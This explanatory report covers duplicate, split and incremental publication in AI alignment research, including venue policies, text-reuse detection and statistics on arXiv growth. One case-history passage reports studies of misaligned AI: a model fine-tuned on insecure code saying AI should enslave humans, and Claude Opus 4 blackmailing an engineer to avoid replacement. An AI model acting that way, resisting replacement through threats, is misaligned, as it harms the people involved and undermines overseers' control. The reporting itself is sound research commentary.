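# Duplicate, split and incremental publication in empirical AI alignment research

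## What counts as duplicate, split or incremental publication?

Duplicate, split and incremental publication all turn a modest amount of research into a larger number of papers. A duplicate reports the same data and conclusions again. Split publication, also called salami slicing, spreads one study over several papers. An incremental paper makes a small change to an existing method or experiment. These practices occur throughout science. They matter to anyone who judges a claim by the number of papers supporting it, because ten papers based on one experiment provide only as much evidence as that experiment. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades. It is much less well documented in AI alignment research, and there appears to be no census of duplicates among alignment preprints.

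### Alignment experiments in outline

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Empirical alignment researchers run experiments, mostly on language models. They train a model or put it in a particular situation, then measure what it does, such as whether it flatters its user or cheats on a programming task when it has the chance. A small training run may take only hours or days, and one trained model can yield dozens of measurements, so researchers can easily get several papers out of one project.

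Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Researchers start with a language model that can already follow instructions to some degree. They collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label, supplied by a person or another model, that marks the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the researchers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started. The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, so optimising hard against it tends to produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

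Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, is a shortcut that needs no separate reward model. Researchers train the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. They don't have to generate or score new answers during training. Many researchers have created variants by changing DPO's loss function, the formula that training minimises. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are among the better-known ones.

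Researchers often compare such methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. If the judge prefers the trained model's answer on 440 of 800 prompts, the win rate is 55%. Many papers train the same freely available base model on the same public preference pairs, then compute the win rate on the same public prompts with the same judge. Two unconnected teams can therefore use mostly the same models and data, and a fault in any that they share affects both results.

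### Where the results appear

Most alignment results first become public as preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Some appear even earlier as posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. AI companies also publish research reports on their own websites, and they often release a model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it.

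Workshops are short meetings attached to a large conference. Many are non-archival, meaning the organisers accept and discuss papers but publish no proceedings. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers the inner workings of neural networks, invited work at any stage because it is non-archival (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

The most prestigious outlets are three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *Understanding Text Recycling* (Hall, Moskovitz and Pemberton, 2021) explains that conference proceedings in computer science are the final form of scholarly work, equal to a journal article in review and standing. Readers from other sciences may instead expect a conference paper to be a draft of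 a journal article. The field also has journals, and papers sometimes move from them to the conferences. NeurIPS (2026) has a Journal Track, where researchers openly present, as posters, papers they have already published in journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

One result can appear in several public versions without anyone breaking a rule. ICLR treats a rejected paper as non-archival, so its authors may submit it elsewhere, changed or unchanged. The rejected submission and its reviews stay on OpenReview, the public reviewing site, with the authors' names attached. Papers withdrawn after the deadline also stay there. For its 2026 conference, ICML adopted a policy of publishing the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version. A reader searching for a finding might find it in a forum post, a preprint, a rejected submission and a proceedings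 paper, possibly under different titles, and also in a paragraph of a system card.

### The practices, with an invented team

A hypothetical team wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with whatever its user believes. The team trains one open model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs, then measures how often the model gives in to a user who is wrong, how accurate its answers are in general, and how often it refuses harmless requests.

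Duplicate publication means publishing the same data and conclusions more than once, whether or not the versions link to each other. For example, a team might present an experiment at a workshop under one title and at a conference under another, with the same numbers and conclusion.

For split publication, the team would write three papers about the one training run, each reporting a single measurement. The Embassy of Good Science's *Salami publication*, an introductory page on a research-integrity website, describes the practice as spreading results over more papers than necessary, and as hard to define. The difficulty is in deciding how many papers are necessary. A second paper may well be clearer if the work on refusals required a new test set and a long analysis of its own, but the case for three papers is poor if all three results fit in one table.

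Text reuse is wording shared by two papers, whoever wrote them and whether or not the later one acknowledges it. Our invented team reuses text if it copies its paragraph on collecting preference pairs into a paper about a different experiment. Hall and colleagues, of the Text Recycling Research Project, study a narrower practice called text recycling, which they define as the use of identical or equivalent prose, visuals or equations, not marked as a quotation, in two documents with at least one author in common. The same copying is plagiarism if the documents have no author in common and the later one doesn't credit the earlier.

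It can be unclear which text is a researcher's "own" when the author list changes between papers. Moskovitz, Hall and Pemberton (2022), in *A Model Text Recycling Policy for Publishers*, report that fewer than 7% of pairs of papers produced under the same US National Science Foundation grant had identical author lists. They recommend asking permission, where practical, from earlier authors who are not on the new paper.

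A paper is incremental if, for example, a second team adds one term to the DPO loss function, retrains the same model on the same preference pairs, and reports a win rate two points higher. A lot of good science is incremental, so the term isn't necessarily a criticism.

Benchmark-chasing means choosing and adjusting methods to raise the score on a shared public test, whether or not the quality the test is meant to measure improves. The second team would be benchmark-chasing if it noticed that the judge favours long answers, tuned its method to produce longer answers, and presented the higher win rate as better alignment.

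### Breach of ethics or weak evidence

Whether duplicate publication, splitting or text reuse breaches publication ethics usually depends on whether the authors concealed it. Publishing an incremental paper is not a breach if the paper describes its change honestly, and neither is tuning a method to a public test if the authors report doing so. Readers may still learn very little from such papers, and a duplicate can be published properly and add nothing to the evidence.

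Medical journals have the most developed rules. In *Overlapping Publications*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) defines duplicate publication as a paper that overlaps substantially with a published one "without clear, visible reference to the previous publication". Under this definition, a paper that clearly refers to the earlier one is not a duplicate, but a careless reader could still count the result twice. The committee's main concern about duplicates of original research is that they can lead to double-counting of data and give a single study too much weight.

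The committee allows a full report to follow a preliminary one, such as a preprint, a conference abstract or a poster. Authors must tell the journal about any preprint and amend the preprint to point to the later version. The committee also accepts secondary publication for a different group of readers. Among other conditions, the editors of both journals must agree, and the second version must faithfully reproduce the data and interpretations of the first, cite it, and have a title that marks it as secondary.

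ICMJE is fairly permissive about splitting. Researchers who run a large trial sometimes plan from the start to publish many papers on separate questions about the same participants, and the committee accepts this as long as readers can see that the papers are connected. The trial's registration number shows the connection. Alignment experiments have no such number in general use, so a search may not link two papers about the same training run unless the authors choose to mention that they share it.

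The committee's guidance advises editors to treat manuscripts that analyse the same data set as "independent", because they may differ in methods or conclusions. Editors should therefore assess each manuscript separately, and each should add substantially to the others. The results are not statistically independent, though the word could suggest it, because any skew in the shared data affects every analysis.

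The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors across disciplines. Its flowchart *Redundant (duplicate) publication in a submitted manuscript* (2021) sorts overlap by severity. Major overlap means the same data with identical or very similar findings, or signs that the authors tried to hide the repetition, for example by changing the title or the order of authors. The editor then asks the authors for an explanation, and honest error is an acceptable one. Without a satisfactory explanation, the editor rejects the manuscript and may inform the authors' institution. Minor overlap includes a shared methods section, a subgroup analysis or a longer follow-up. In these cases, the editor asks the authors to cite the original paper or remove the overlapping material, and the review continues.

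Shared wording alone is less serious. BioMed Central's *Text recycling guidelines*, written in consultation with COPE, say that repetition in a methods section may be unavoidable and can be useful. Repetition in the results is almost always unacceptable if it repeats published data, and editors should then consider whether the paper is a duplicate publication. COPE's *Text Recycling Guidelines*, a short summary of the same advice, add that undisclosed overlap is unlikely to be acceptable.

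The Text Recycling Research Project classifies cases by what an author takes and where it goes. Its categories translate easily to alignment work:

- Developmental recycling draws on unpublished documents, as when a poster becomes a paper. Hall and colleagues regard it as usually ethical.
- Generative recycling puts portions of a published paper into a new one that makes its own contribution. The copied paragraph on preference pairs is an example. Its acceptability depends on the amount, the kind of material and the authors' openness about it.
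- Adaptive publication takes the central content to a different readership or genre, for example from a conference paper to a magazine article. It requires openness and, usually, the first publisher's permission.
- Duplicate publication offers the same content to the same audience in the same genre, and is rarely ethical.

Hall and colleagues also warn against rewording recycled passages, a common way to avoid verbatim reuse. When the audience and genre are the same, new wording can leave readers unsure whether the method has changed. This warning is quite relevant to training experiments. If a team describes the same set of preference pairs in two different ways, a reader may reasonably think there are two sets.

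US law is more lenient than the journals about copying from one's own work. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the federal rule for research with public health funding, took effect in January 2025. Its section on plagiarism, *42 C.F.R. § 93.227* (2025), excludes such copying from the definition of research misconduct. Most alignment research has no public health funding, so the rule would seldom apply, but it shows that US regulators treat self-duplication very differently from fabrication or theft.

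### What the machine-learning conferences forbid

ICLR's organisers draw the line differently. Their dual submission policy for 2027, which repeats the wording of the 2026 guide, rules out submissions that are "identical (or substantially similar)" to a version that another conference or journal has published, has accepted or is still considering. It exempts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)" and papers presented at workshops without publication proceedings. Prior publication therefore means publication in an archival venue with peer review, regardless of how widely the paper has been read.

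ICLR gives no reasons for these exemptions in its policy. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its main track handbook that preprints give authors a public date-stamp on their work and let the scientific community see it in good time. Without a preprint, the wait is considerable. Authors who submitted to ICLR 2027 by September 16, 2026 were to hear the decision on December 9, and those whose papers were rejected would then have to submit them elsewhere. The organisers do not explain the exemption for workshops, but the reasons are easy to infer. A workshop without proceedings leaves the conference paper as the first archival version, and people bring unfinished work there to improve it.

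Much of what ICLR forbids resembles duplicate submission, which medical journals cover with a separate rule. ICMJE's editors object to simultaneous submission partly because two journals may unknowingly review, edit and publish the same manuscript. That concern is about reviewers' time and who holds the right to publish. Double-counting of evidence is a different problem, and a policy that exempts preprints and workshop papers does not address most of it.

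Medical journals and machine-learning conferences give authors nearly opposite instructions about disclosing preprints. A medical author must tell the journal about the preprint and link to it. Machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a link to a signed preprint would reveal them. ICLR therefore permits a nearly identical version on arXiv if the submission does not explicitly refer to it, NeurIPS lets authors submit such work without citing the preprint, and ICML forbids the submitted version to mention it. Anonymity is no longer needed after the decision, but ICLR's dual submission policy does not require the published paper to list its earlier versions. Some authors add a note, but readers cannot infer from a missing note that there was no earlier version. If a submission follows up on a different paper by the same authors, they must cite that paper, using the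 third person to stay anonymous.

The conferences have also begun to address splitting, but their definitions differ somewhat. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues use "thinly sliced contributions" for large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, which covers much incremental work. For NeurIPS, "thin slicing" includes submitting two or more very similar papers in the hope that one is accepted, which is closer to duplication. Both conferences treat an author's overlapping submissions as prior work, and may reject a paper if another of those submissions would make it too incremental. ICML goes further by requiring authors to cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper and to provide anonymised copies so that reviewers can compare them.

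None of these rules applies to a forum post, a company report or a preprint that its authors never submit anywhere. In those cases, the authors decide whether to mention an earlier version.

### Two tests

A pair of papers can meet ICLR's rules and break a medical journal's, or the other way round, so the rules are a poor guide to the pair's value as evidence. Readers can judge that value better by asking whether the later paper discloses the earlier one and whether it adds independent evidence, meaning results whose errors do not come from the same runs, data, base model or judge.

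If the sycophancy team's conference paper cites the workshop version and repeats its numbers, the team has disclosed the overlap but added no evidence, and a careful reader will count the result once. If the team also changes the title and omits the citation, it has neither disclosed the overlap nor added evidence. COPE classes this sort of case as major overlap.

The answers can also differ in the opposite way. Suppose the team repeats the experiment on a different base model, with new preference pairs and human judges, but doesn't mention the first study. The new evidence is real, but readers won't know that it is a replication, and if the two results differ, they won't be able to ask why.

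The second team, which added a term to the loss function, is the hardest to classify. It cites everyone it should, so disclosure is complete, and its training runs are new, which gives some protection against a lucky run. But its results are only partly independent of the earlier ones, because it uses the same base model, preference pairs and judge. If that judge favours long answers, twenty more teams could each publish a new variant, cite all the others, and report the same bias as progress.

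## How is text reuse measured, and how common is it?

Text reuse is the easiest of these practices to count, because a computer can find shared wording without anyone judging whether the sharing is legitimate. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) provides the main baseline for preprints. It compared the full texts of about 757,000 papers posted on arXiv between mid-1991 and mid-2012.

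### Reducing a paper to fingerprints

A collection of that size contains more than 270 billion possible pairs of papers, too many to compare word by word. Citron and Ginsparg instead reduced each paper to a set of numbers and looked for numbers that two papers had in common. They worked in six steps:

1. They extracted the text of each paper and removed the reference section, because papers on one topic naturally cite the same works. They also took out quotations where they could identify them, and excluded papers by very large experimental collaborations, whose long author lists can look like copied text.
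2. They cut the text into every possible sequence of seven consecutive words. A text of 8,000 words gives 7,994 overlapping sequences. Seven words are just enough to avoid matches on stock phrases such as "this paper is organized as follows", which has six.
3. They converted each sequence into a number called a hash. The same seven words always give the same hash, and different words almost always give a different one.
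4. They kept only some of the hashes, a step called winnowing. Every run of 12 words contains six of the sequences, and from each run they kept the one with the lowest hash. Neighbouring runs often have the same lowest hash, so this cut the number of hashes by a factor of about 3.6.
5. They dropped common sequences, meaning those that at least four unconnected groups of authors had used. This removed another 4%.
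6. They counted how many of the remaining hashes each pair of papers shared.

Winnowing works because the choice of hash depends only on the words in the run. Suppose two papers both contain the sentence "We showed each pair of answers to three raters and recorded votes". Its 12 words form six overlapping seven-word sequences, with hashes of 812, 305, 967, 144, 590 and 731. Winnowing keeps 144, the lowest, in both papers, so they still match after most of the hashes are discarded. A shared run of 12 or more words always leaves a match at this stage, but a run of seven to 11 words may not.

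Small edits make copying much harder to detect, though. If the second paper has "four raters" instead of "three raters", five of the six sequences change. The only unchanged sequence is "we showed each pair of answers to". Its hash, 812, was not the one kept from this run, so the comparison could easily miss the copied sentence.

For typical amounts of copying, each shared sequence corresponds to six or seven shared words. Two papers with 100 sequences in common therefore share about 650 words, or 35 sentences, which is roughly 8% of the average paper in the collection (about 8,000 words). When one paper copies another completely, there is one shared sequence for every 3.6 words, so a full duplicate of an 8,000-word paper would share about 2,200 sequences with the original.

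The lengths of seven and 12 words came from an earlier study, *Plagiarism Detection in arXiv* (2006), by Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues. They tried various lengths on 7,200 physics papers and checked by hand which matches were real copying. They considered the values adequate but not optimal.

Their results also show that raw counts need heavy filtering. Among 284,834 papers, they found 330,306 pairs with at least four similar sentences, but only 17,621 of those pairs had no author in common. After they removed pairs with a likely innocent explanation, such as authors who had previously written a paper together, 677 were left. They examined the top 20 closely and judged 16 to be plagiarism. In one of the other four, both papers quoted the same passage from Einstein. Physics Today reported that about 10% of all the papers had text that overlapped with another document, and that less than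 1% were still suspect after filtering.

### Who reuses text, and where

Citron and Ginsparg sorted pairs of papers with overlapping text into three classes. A pair was "common author" if the papers shared at least one author. Otherwise, it was "cited" if one paper cited the other and "uncited" if neither did. About 100,000 common-author pairs shared at least 100 sequences, and about 3,000 shared at least 1,000. Cited overlap was roughly ten times rarer than common-author overlap, and uncited overlap roughly a hundred times rarer. Only about ten uncited pairs shared at least 500 sequences.

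Even some of the uncited pairs do not involve plagiarism. Suppose Ann and Carl write a paper together, and each later reuses the same paragraph from it in a paper with different coauthors. The two later papers have no author in common and may not cite each other, so the shared text looks like copying between strangers.

Most of the reuse was by authors repeating themselves, and much of it was in documents where readers expect it. Citron and Ginsparg used keywords in submitters' descriptions to identify reviews, theses, conference proceedings and similar papers. In about 7% of these, at least half of the sequences also appeared in another arXiv paper, compared with under 0.6% of other papers. A thesis made up of a student's published articles would easily meet this threshold.

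This division suits physics, where conferences have little prestige and authors often reuse journal articles in the proceedings. Citron and Ginsparg note that heavy self-copying is not the norm in computer science, where conference papers count as final publications. Applying the same division to alignment papers might set aside the most important versions of the work.

The next count covers authors with at least four papers and excludes review-type papers. It shows how many of the 127,270 authors had substantial overlap in more than a given share of their papers.

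| Class of overlap | Shared sequences needed | Authors with overlap in more than 4% of papers | Authors with overlap in at least 24% of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common author | 100 (about 35 sentences) | 51,060 | 14,020 |
| Cited | 20 (about 7 sentences) | 11,860 | 1,600 |
| Uncited | 20 (about 7 sentences) | 1,010 | 210 |

Citron and Ginsparg conclude that a minority of serial offenders is responsible for most of the heavy reuse. The evidence is strong for uncited copying, which fewer than 0.2% of authors did in at least 24% of their papers. It is weaker for self-reuse, which about 11% of authors did in at least 24% of their papers and 40% did in more than 4%. However, a single overlapping paper puts anyone with fewer than 25 papers above 4%.

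Citron and Ginsparg examined 116,490 papers, mainly in astrophysics and high-energy physics, and found that papers with more copied text tended to have fewer citations. The rank correlation between the copied share and the median number of citations was −0.74. They calculated this from medians, so the link is probably much weaker for individual papers. The correlation also doesn't show that copying reduces citations, since people who copy a lot may work on less active topics. The pattern held among papers from Germany, France and Italy, three countries with relatively little copying, so differences between countries are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

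These findings are a historical baseline for alignment research. The papers are mostly from physics, and the data end in 2012, years before researchers began training language models with RLHF or could use chatbots to reword text.

### Two later counts

In *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021) present a much larger collection, Webis-STEREO-21, which covers all the major scientific disciplines. They searched 4.2 million papers and found 91 million reused passages. They looked for matching sequences of eight words, then joined matches within 250 characters of each other, so a copied passage with a short new sentence in the middle still counts as one case.

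Most of the 91 million cases are trivial. Nine in ten cover at most 1% of a paper, and most are in the last 5% of the text, where authors put acknowledgements, copyright notices and contribution statements. Fewer than 1% of cases cover more than a fifth of a paper, but that could still be as many as 900,000 cases. Gienapp and colleagues deliberately did not classify cases as legitimate or illegitimate.

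They tested their method on a standard set of artificially disguised plagiarism. About 93% of what it flagged was real reuse, but it found only 46% of the reuse in the set. It found 10% of the reuse when the copied material was a human-written summary of the source.

Mariani, Francopoulo and Paroubek studied a field closer to alignment research in *A Study of Reuse and Plagiarism in Speech and Natural Language Processing* (2016), which covers 65,003 papers on speech and language processing published between 1965 and 2015. They reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that changing a singular to a plural would not hide a match, and again compared sequences of seven words. They flagged a pair of papers only if the two shared at least 50 sequences and these made up at least 4% of all the different sequences in the two papers combined.

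By this measure, 11,372 overlapping pairs of papers shared an author and 220 did not. In 116 of the 220, neither paper cited the other. The researchers examined these 116 and found ordinary explanations for all but three, which involved a single paper patched together from three others. Plagiarism between strangers was evidently very rare in this literature, but authors often reused their own text without disclosing it. Across all the overlapping pairs, the later paper cited its source only about 40% of the time, and only 25% of the time when both appeared in the same year.

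### What word matching misses

The amount of matching text is a poor measure of how often results are repeated. Researchers can reword a paper and publish the same data again without repeating any seven-word sequence. Two papers also sometimes share a long methods section but report entirely different experiments.

Language models have made rewording easy. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, had language models rewrite published medical papers, changed the numbers slightly, and submitted three of the manuscripts to iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that publishers use. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%. No single source accounted for more than 5% of a manuscript, so none of the three would have raised an automatic warning. Each manuscript took about two hours to make. Three manuscripts are too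 few to estimate how often this evades detection, but they show that it can be done with little skill or time.

The same team also counted duplicates without relying on wording. They took papers based on NHANES, a large US health survey with public data, and counted two as redundant if they tested the same exposure against the same outcome in the same national population, with only minor differences such as the survey years. Of 3,465 papers on a predefined list of exposures and outcomes, 411 (12%) were redundant. Six papers in one year reported the link between the same diet-and-lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease. The list leaned towards topics already associated with paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), so 12% is not an estimate of the rate in medicine generally.

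Computers can also compare meaning, to some extent. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) converted passages of about 160 words into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two passages have similar content. They counted two passages as a match only if the embeddings were very close, the passages shared at least six distinctive terms but no five-word sequence, and the papers had no author in common.

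They applied this test to eight fields, comparing each year's papers with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years so that growth in the literature would not inflate the result. From 2015 to 2020, on average, 0.43% of a paper's text resembled recent work. By 2025 the figure was 1.34%, and a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. They detected a citation between the two papers in only about 5% of matched pairs.

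Similar passages don't necessarily contain the same finding. Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model summarise the main idea of each passage and compare the summaries. Only about 6% of the matched pairs made essentially the same point. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but their study was not designed to establish the cause.

### Borrowed ideas in AI-generated research

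Experts in a field can recognise a borrowed method even when the wording is new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language processing to look for borrowing in 50 research documents written by AI systems. Of these, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to show what AI systems could do.

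Gupta and Pruthi asked the experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to search for its source. The experts scored similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the document's method corresponded step by step to one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant part of the method was a mixture of two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors and lowered the score if those authors disagreed.

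Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 with the source authors' confirmation. The figure rises to 36% with cases in which the authors could not be reached. In one proposal, the "resonance graph" was what an existing paper called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method matched too. Reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because their task was to judge novelty and feasibility.

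The 24% figure comes from AI-generated documents, not a sample of published papers, so it does not estimate plagiarism in the literature. The study also had no comparison group of human-written proposals. Experts who are told to find plagiarism may overreport it, and source authors did lower four scores by two points or more. The model dates from 2024, and current systems could do better or worse.

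Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors. They had another model, GPT-4o, write disguised versions of 480 published papers, then measured how often each detector identified the plagiarism:

| Detector | Plagiarism identified |
|---|---|
| Language model that is given the source paper | 89% with either model |
| Language model that searches a database of papers | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
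| Language model relying on memory | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 33% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0% of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% of 36 |

The gap between the top two rows suggests that finding the source is harder than recognising the similarity. Because every document in the test was plagiarised, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original paper.

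### How to take a census of alignment preprints

There is no census of alignment or RLHF preprints, so the nearest figure comes from a side analysis by Doron-Arad and Mossel of papers that arXiv lists under all three of its categories for language, machine learning and artificial intelligence. The average share of text resembling earlier work rose from about 0.12% in 2015–2020 to about 0.34% in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect more opportunities for a match, because this analysis compared papers with all the available earlier work, and that pool grew greatly. It also excluded pairs of papers with a common author, so the figure doesn't cover teams that published their own study twice.

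A census could start with the public comments lines of alignment papers on arXiv. Since June 2011, arXiv has used the seven-word method to screen new submissions against its collection. If the overlap is large, it adds an "admin note" to the paper's comments line, identifying the earlier paper. When Citron and Ginsparg described the system, about 250 submissions a month received a note, just over 3% of the total. Authors can also add their own notes, for example to say that a new paper supersedes an old one. A short program could collect both kinds.

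The resulting figure would be a minimum. The threshold for a note is high, and higher still if the papers share an author. Papers that their authors describe as reviews, theses or conference proceedings are exempt from notes about their source articles, and the exemption for proceedings could hide many duplicates in machine learning. The screening also covers only arXiv, so it misses a result that first appeared in a forum post or company report. A note is not a finding of misconduct, and an author who openly expands a workshop paper may well receive one.

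For a fuller count, researchers would first have to decide which papers belong to the field, since arXiv has no alignment category. They could search the three categories above for terms such as "RLHF", "preference optimization" and "reward hacking", then add forum posts, workshop papers and company reports. They could then run seven-word matching on the full texts with a lower threshold than arXiv's, perhaps 20 shared sequences. They would need to count surveys separately, because several near-identical surveys can summarise the same experiments.

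Comparing the experiments themselves would be slower. For a random sample of papers, readers would record the base model, training data, benchmark, judge and main results, then search for other papers with the same combination. Maupin and colleagues did the equivalent when they matched exposures and outcomes. Many unrelated teams use the same models and data, so a match on those alone would be weak evidence of duplication. If two papers report several scores that are identical to the decimal place, they probably share a training run, or one copied its figures from the other. The readers would have to include papers with no shared wording, or they would miss the same cases as the text search. They would sometimes have to ask the authors whether two papers came from one run.

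A sample of 1,000 papers would be enough for a useful first estimate. If 3% of them repeated an earlier study, the 95% margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. That would be precise enough to show whether duplication is rare or routine in alignment research, but detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5% in a year would require a much larger sample.

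## Why does one result appear in several papers, and is splitting on the rise?

Text matching can show that two papers overlap, but following one result from its first appearance to its last helps explain why. In each of the three histories below, researchers published the same central experiment more than once. All three cases are prominent, so they can't show how common the practice is.

### Three publication histories

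At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, a team mostly from Google Research presented *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which compares sixteen RLHF algorithms on a standard benchmark. A larger version, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference. It compares seventeen algorithms on two benchmarks, one for summarising Reddit posts and one for helpful and harmless answers. It uses two kinds of reward, a trained reward model and a score calculated by fixed rules.

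The conference paper doesn't cite the workshop version, but it contains signs of an earlier version. The abstract mentions "this expanded analysis" without identifying the smaller one, and the introduction still gives the number of algorithms as sixteen. The two abstracts share nine seven-word sequences, despite small changes such as "favored" for "popular" and "investigation" for "exploration".

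None of this is evidence of misconduct. Conference rules on workshop papers and anonymity could explain the missing citation. But someone who reads only the conference paper won't learn that part of the comparison is a year old. The second benchmark appears to be new evidence. How much of the rest is new is less clear, because Spangher and colleagues give a single total of more than 3,500 training runs without separating out any they had already reported. Anyone pooling results should treat the two papers as one study.

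In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues posted a preprint called *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and found that it then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The team presented the paper at ICML that summer. In January 2026, *Nature* published a version for a general scientific readership, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

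Betley and colleagues clearly disclose that their *Nature* paper overlaps with their previous work, although a changed title can be a sign of concealment. They state in the abstract that they had observed the effect in that earlier work. They also report misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases and discuss studies that other teams had done in the meantime. The added runs are only partly independent of the first, since the central experiment still uses the same insecure code. Better support comes from other teams that produced the effect with different training data, such as bad medical advice.

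Anthropic published three accounts of its blackmail tests in 2025. The first appeared in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. In June, a long post titled *Agentic Misalignment* extended the tests to 16 models from several companies. A preprint with nearly the same title followed on arXiv in October.

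The post refers to the system card, and the preprint covers the same 16 models, so few readers would mistake them for separate projects. Readers could more easily misread the post's 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 as a second study confirming the 84%, when both figures come from one company testing one model in closely related scenarios. The results for other companies' models were new in June, although they share the scenarios and any faults in them. The October preprint mainly made the work easier to cite.

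None of these teams split a study, since each later version repeated the main experiment, usually with additions. Judging by the venues, they probably had ordinary reasons for repeating it. *Nature* reaches scientists who don't read ICML papers, and a company can publicise a worrying result in a system card months before a full paper is ready.

### Growth in papers and in authors

If researchers were splitting their studies more often, the number of papers would tend to rise. It has certainly risen on arXiv:

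| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | – |

Submissions to arXiv took about eight years to double, then doubled again in two years. Most of the submission figures come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a cap on submissions. The 2025 figure comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the October record comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

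Growth in arXiv submissions varies widely by field. 闻乐 (2026), who covered the announcement for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. In the blog post *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, paulgp calculated that yearly growth in economics rose only from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026. paulgp also warns against the common mistake of counting papers by the date of their last update. Authors can revise an arXiv paper at any time, so this method moves some old papers into recent months and exaggerates the rise.

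闻乐 also reports that arXiv named "salami papers" among the kinds of weak submission it was seeing more often. Moderators are well placed to notice a change, but their impression is not a measured rate.

For computer science, there is a detailed breakdown of the growth. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, asked how much of it came from more people publishing and how much from each person publishing more. They divided every paper equally among its authors, so each author of a four-author paper received a quarter of a paper. If we add up everyone's shares, we get back the number of papers. Therefore:

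papers = number of authors × average fractional output

Li and colleagues used logarithms to assign each factor a share of the growth because the two factors multiply. Suppose the number of authors doubles and average output rises by 10%. The number of papers then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. The natural logarithms of 2 and 1.1 are 0.693 and 0.095, which add up to 0.788, the logarithm of 2.2. Author growth therefore accounts for 0.693 / 0.788, or 88%, of the increase.

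Between 2022 and 2025, an increase in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv, and higher output per author for 1.1%. As a check, Li and colleagues also credited each paper entirely to its first author, which put the shares at 91.1% and 8.9%. From 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, average output fell under fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors, so author growth accounted for slightly more than 100% of the increase in papers. The share was 102.7% for the eight AI-related categories combined, which are probably the closest available match for alignment research.

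The average barely changed even though many individuals were publishing more. The next table divides authors by whether they published computer science papers on arXiv in 2021, 2025 or both. The last two columns are the number of authors multiplied by their average output.

| Group | Authors | Average in 2021 | Average in 2025 | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
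| Published in 2021, not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,900 | – |
| First published on arXiv after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,900 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,000 |
| Everyone | – | 0.498 | 0.493 | 77,500 | 152,200 |

Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their average output by 41.3%. They produced about 19,700 more papers in 2025, roughly a quarter of the net increase. Newcomers averaged only a third as many papers as these authors but made up two-thirds of all authors in 2025, which kept the overall average almost unchanged. Established researchers therefore changed their habits more than one might infer from the 98.9% figure.

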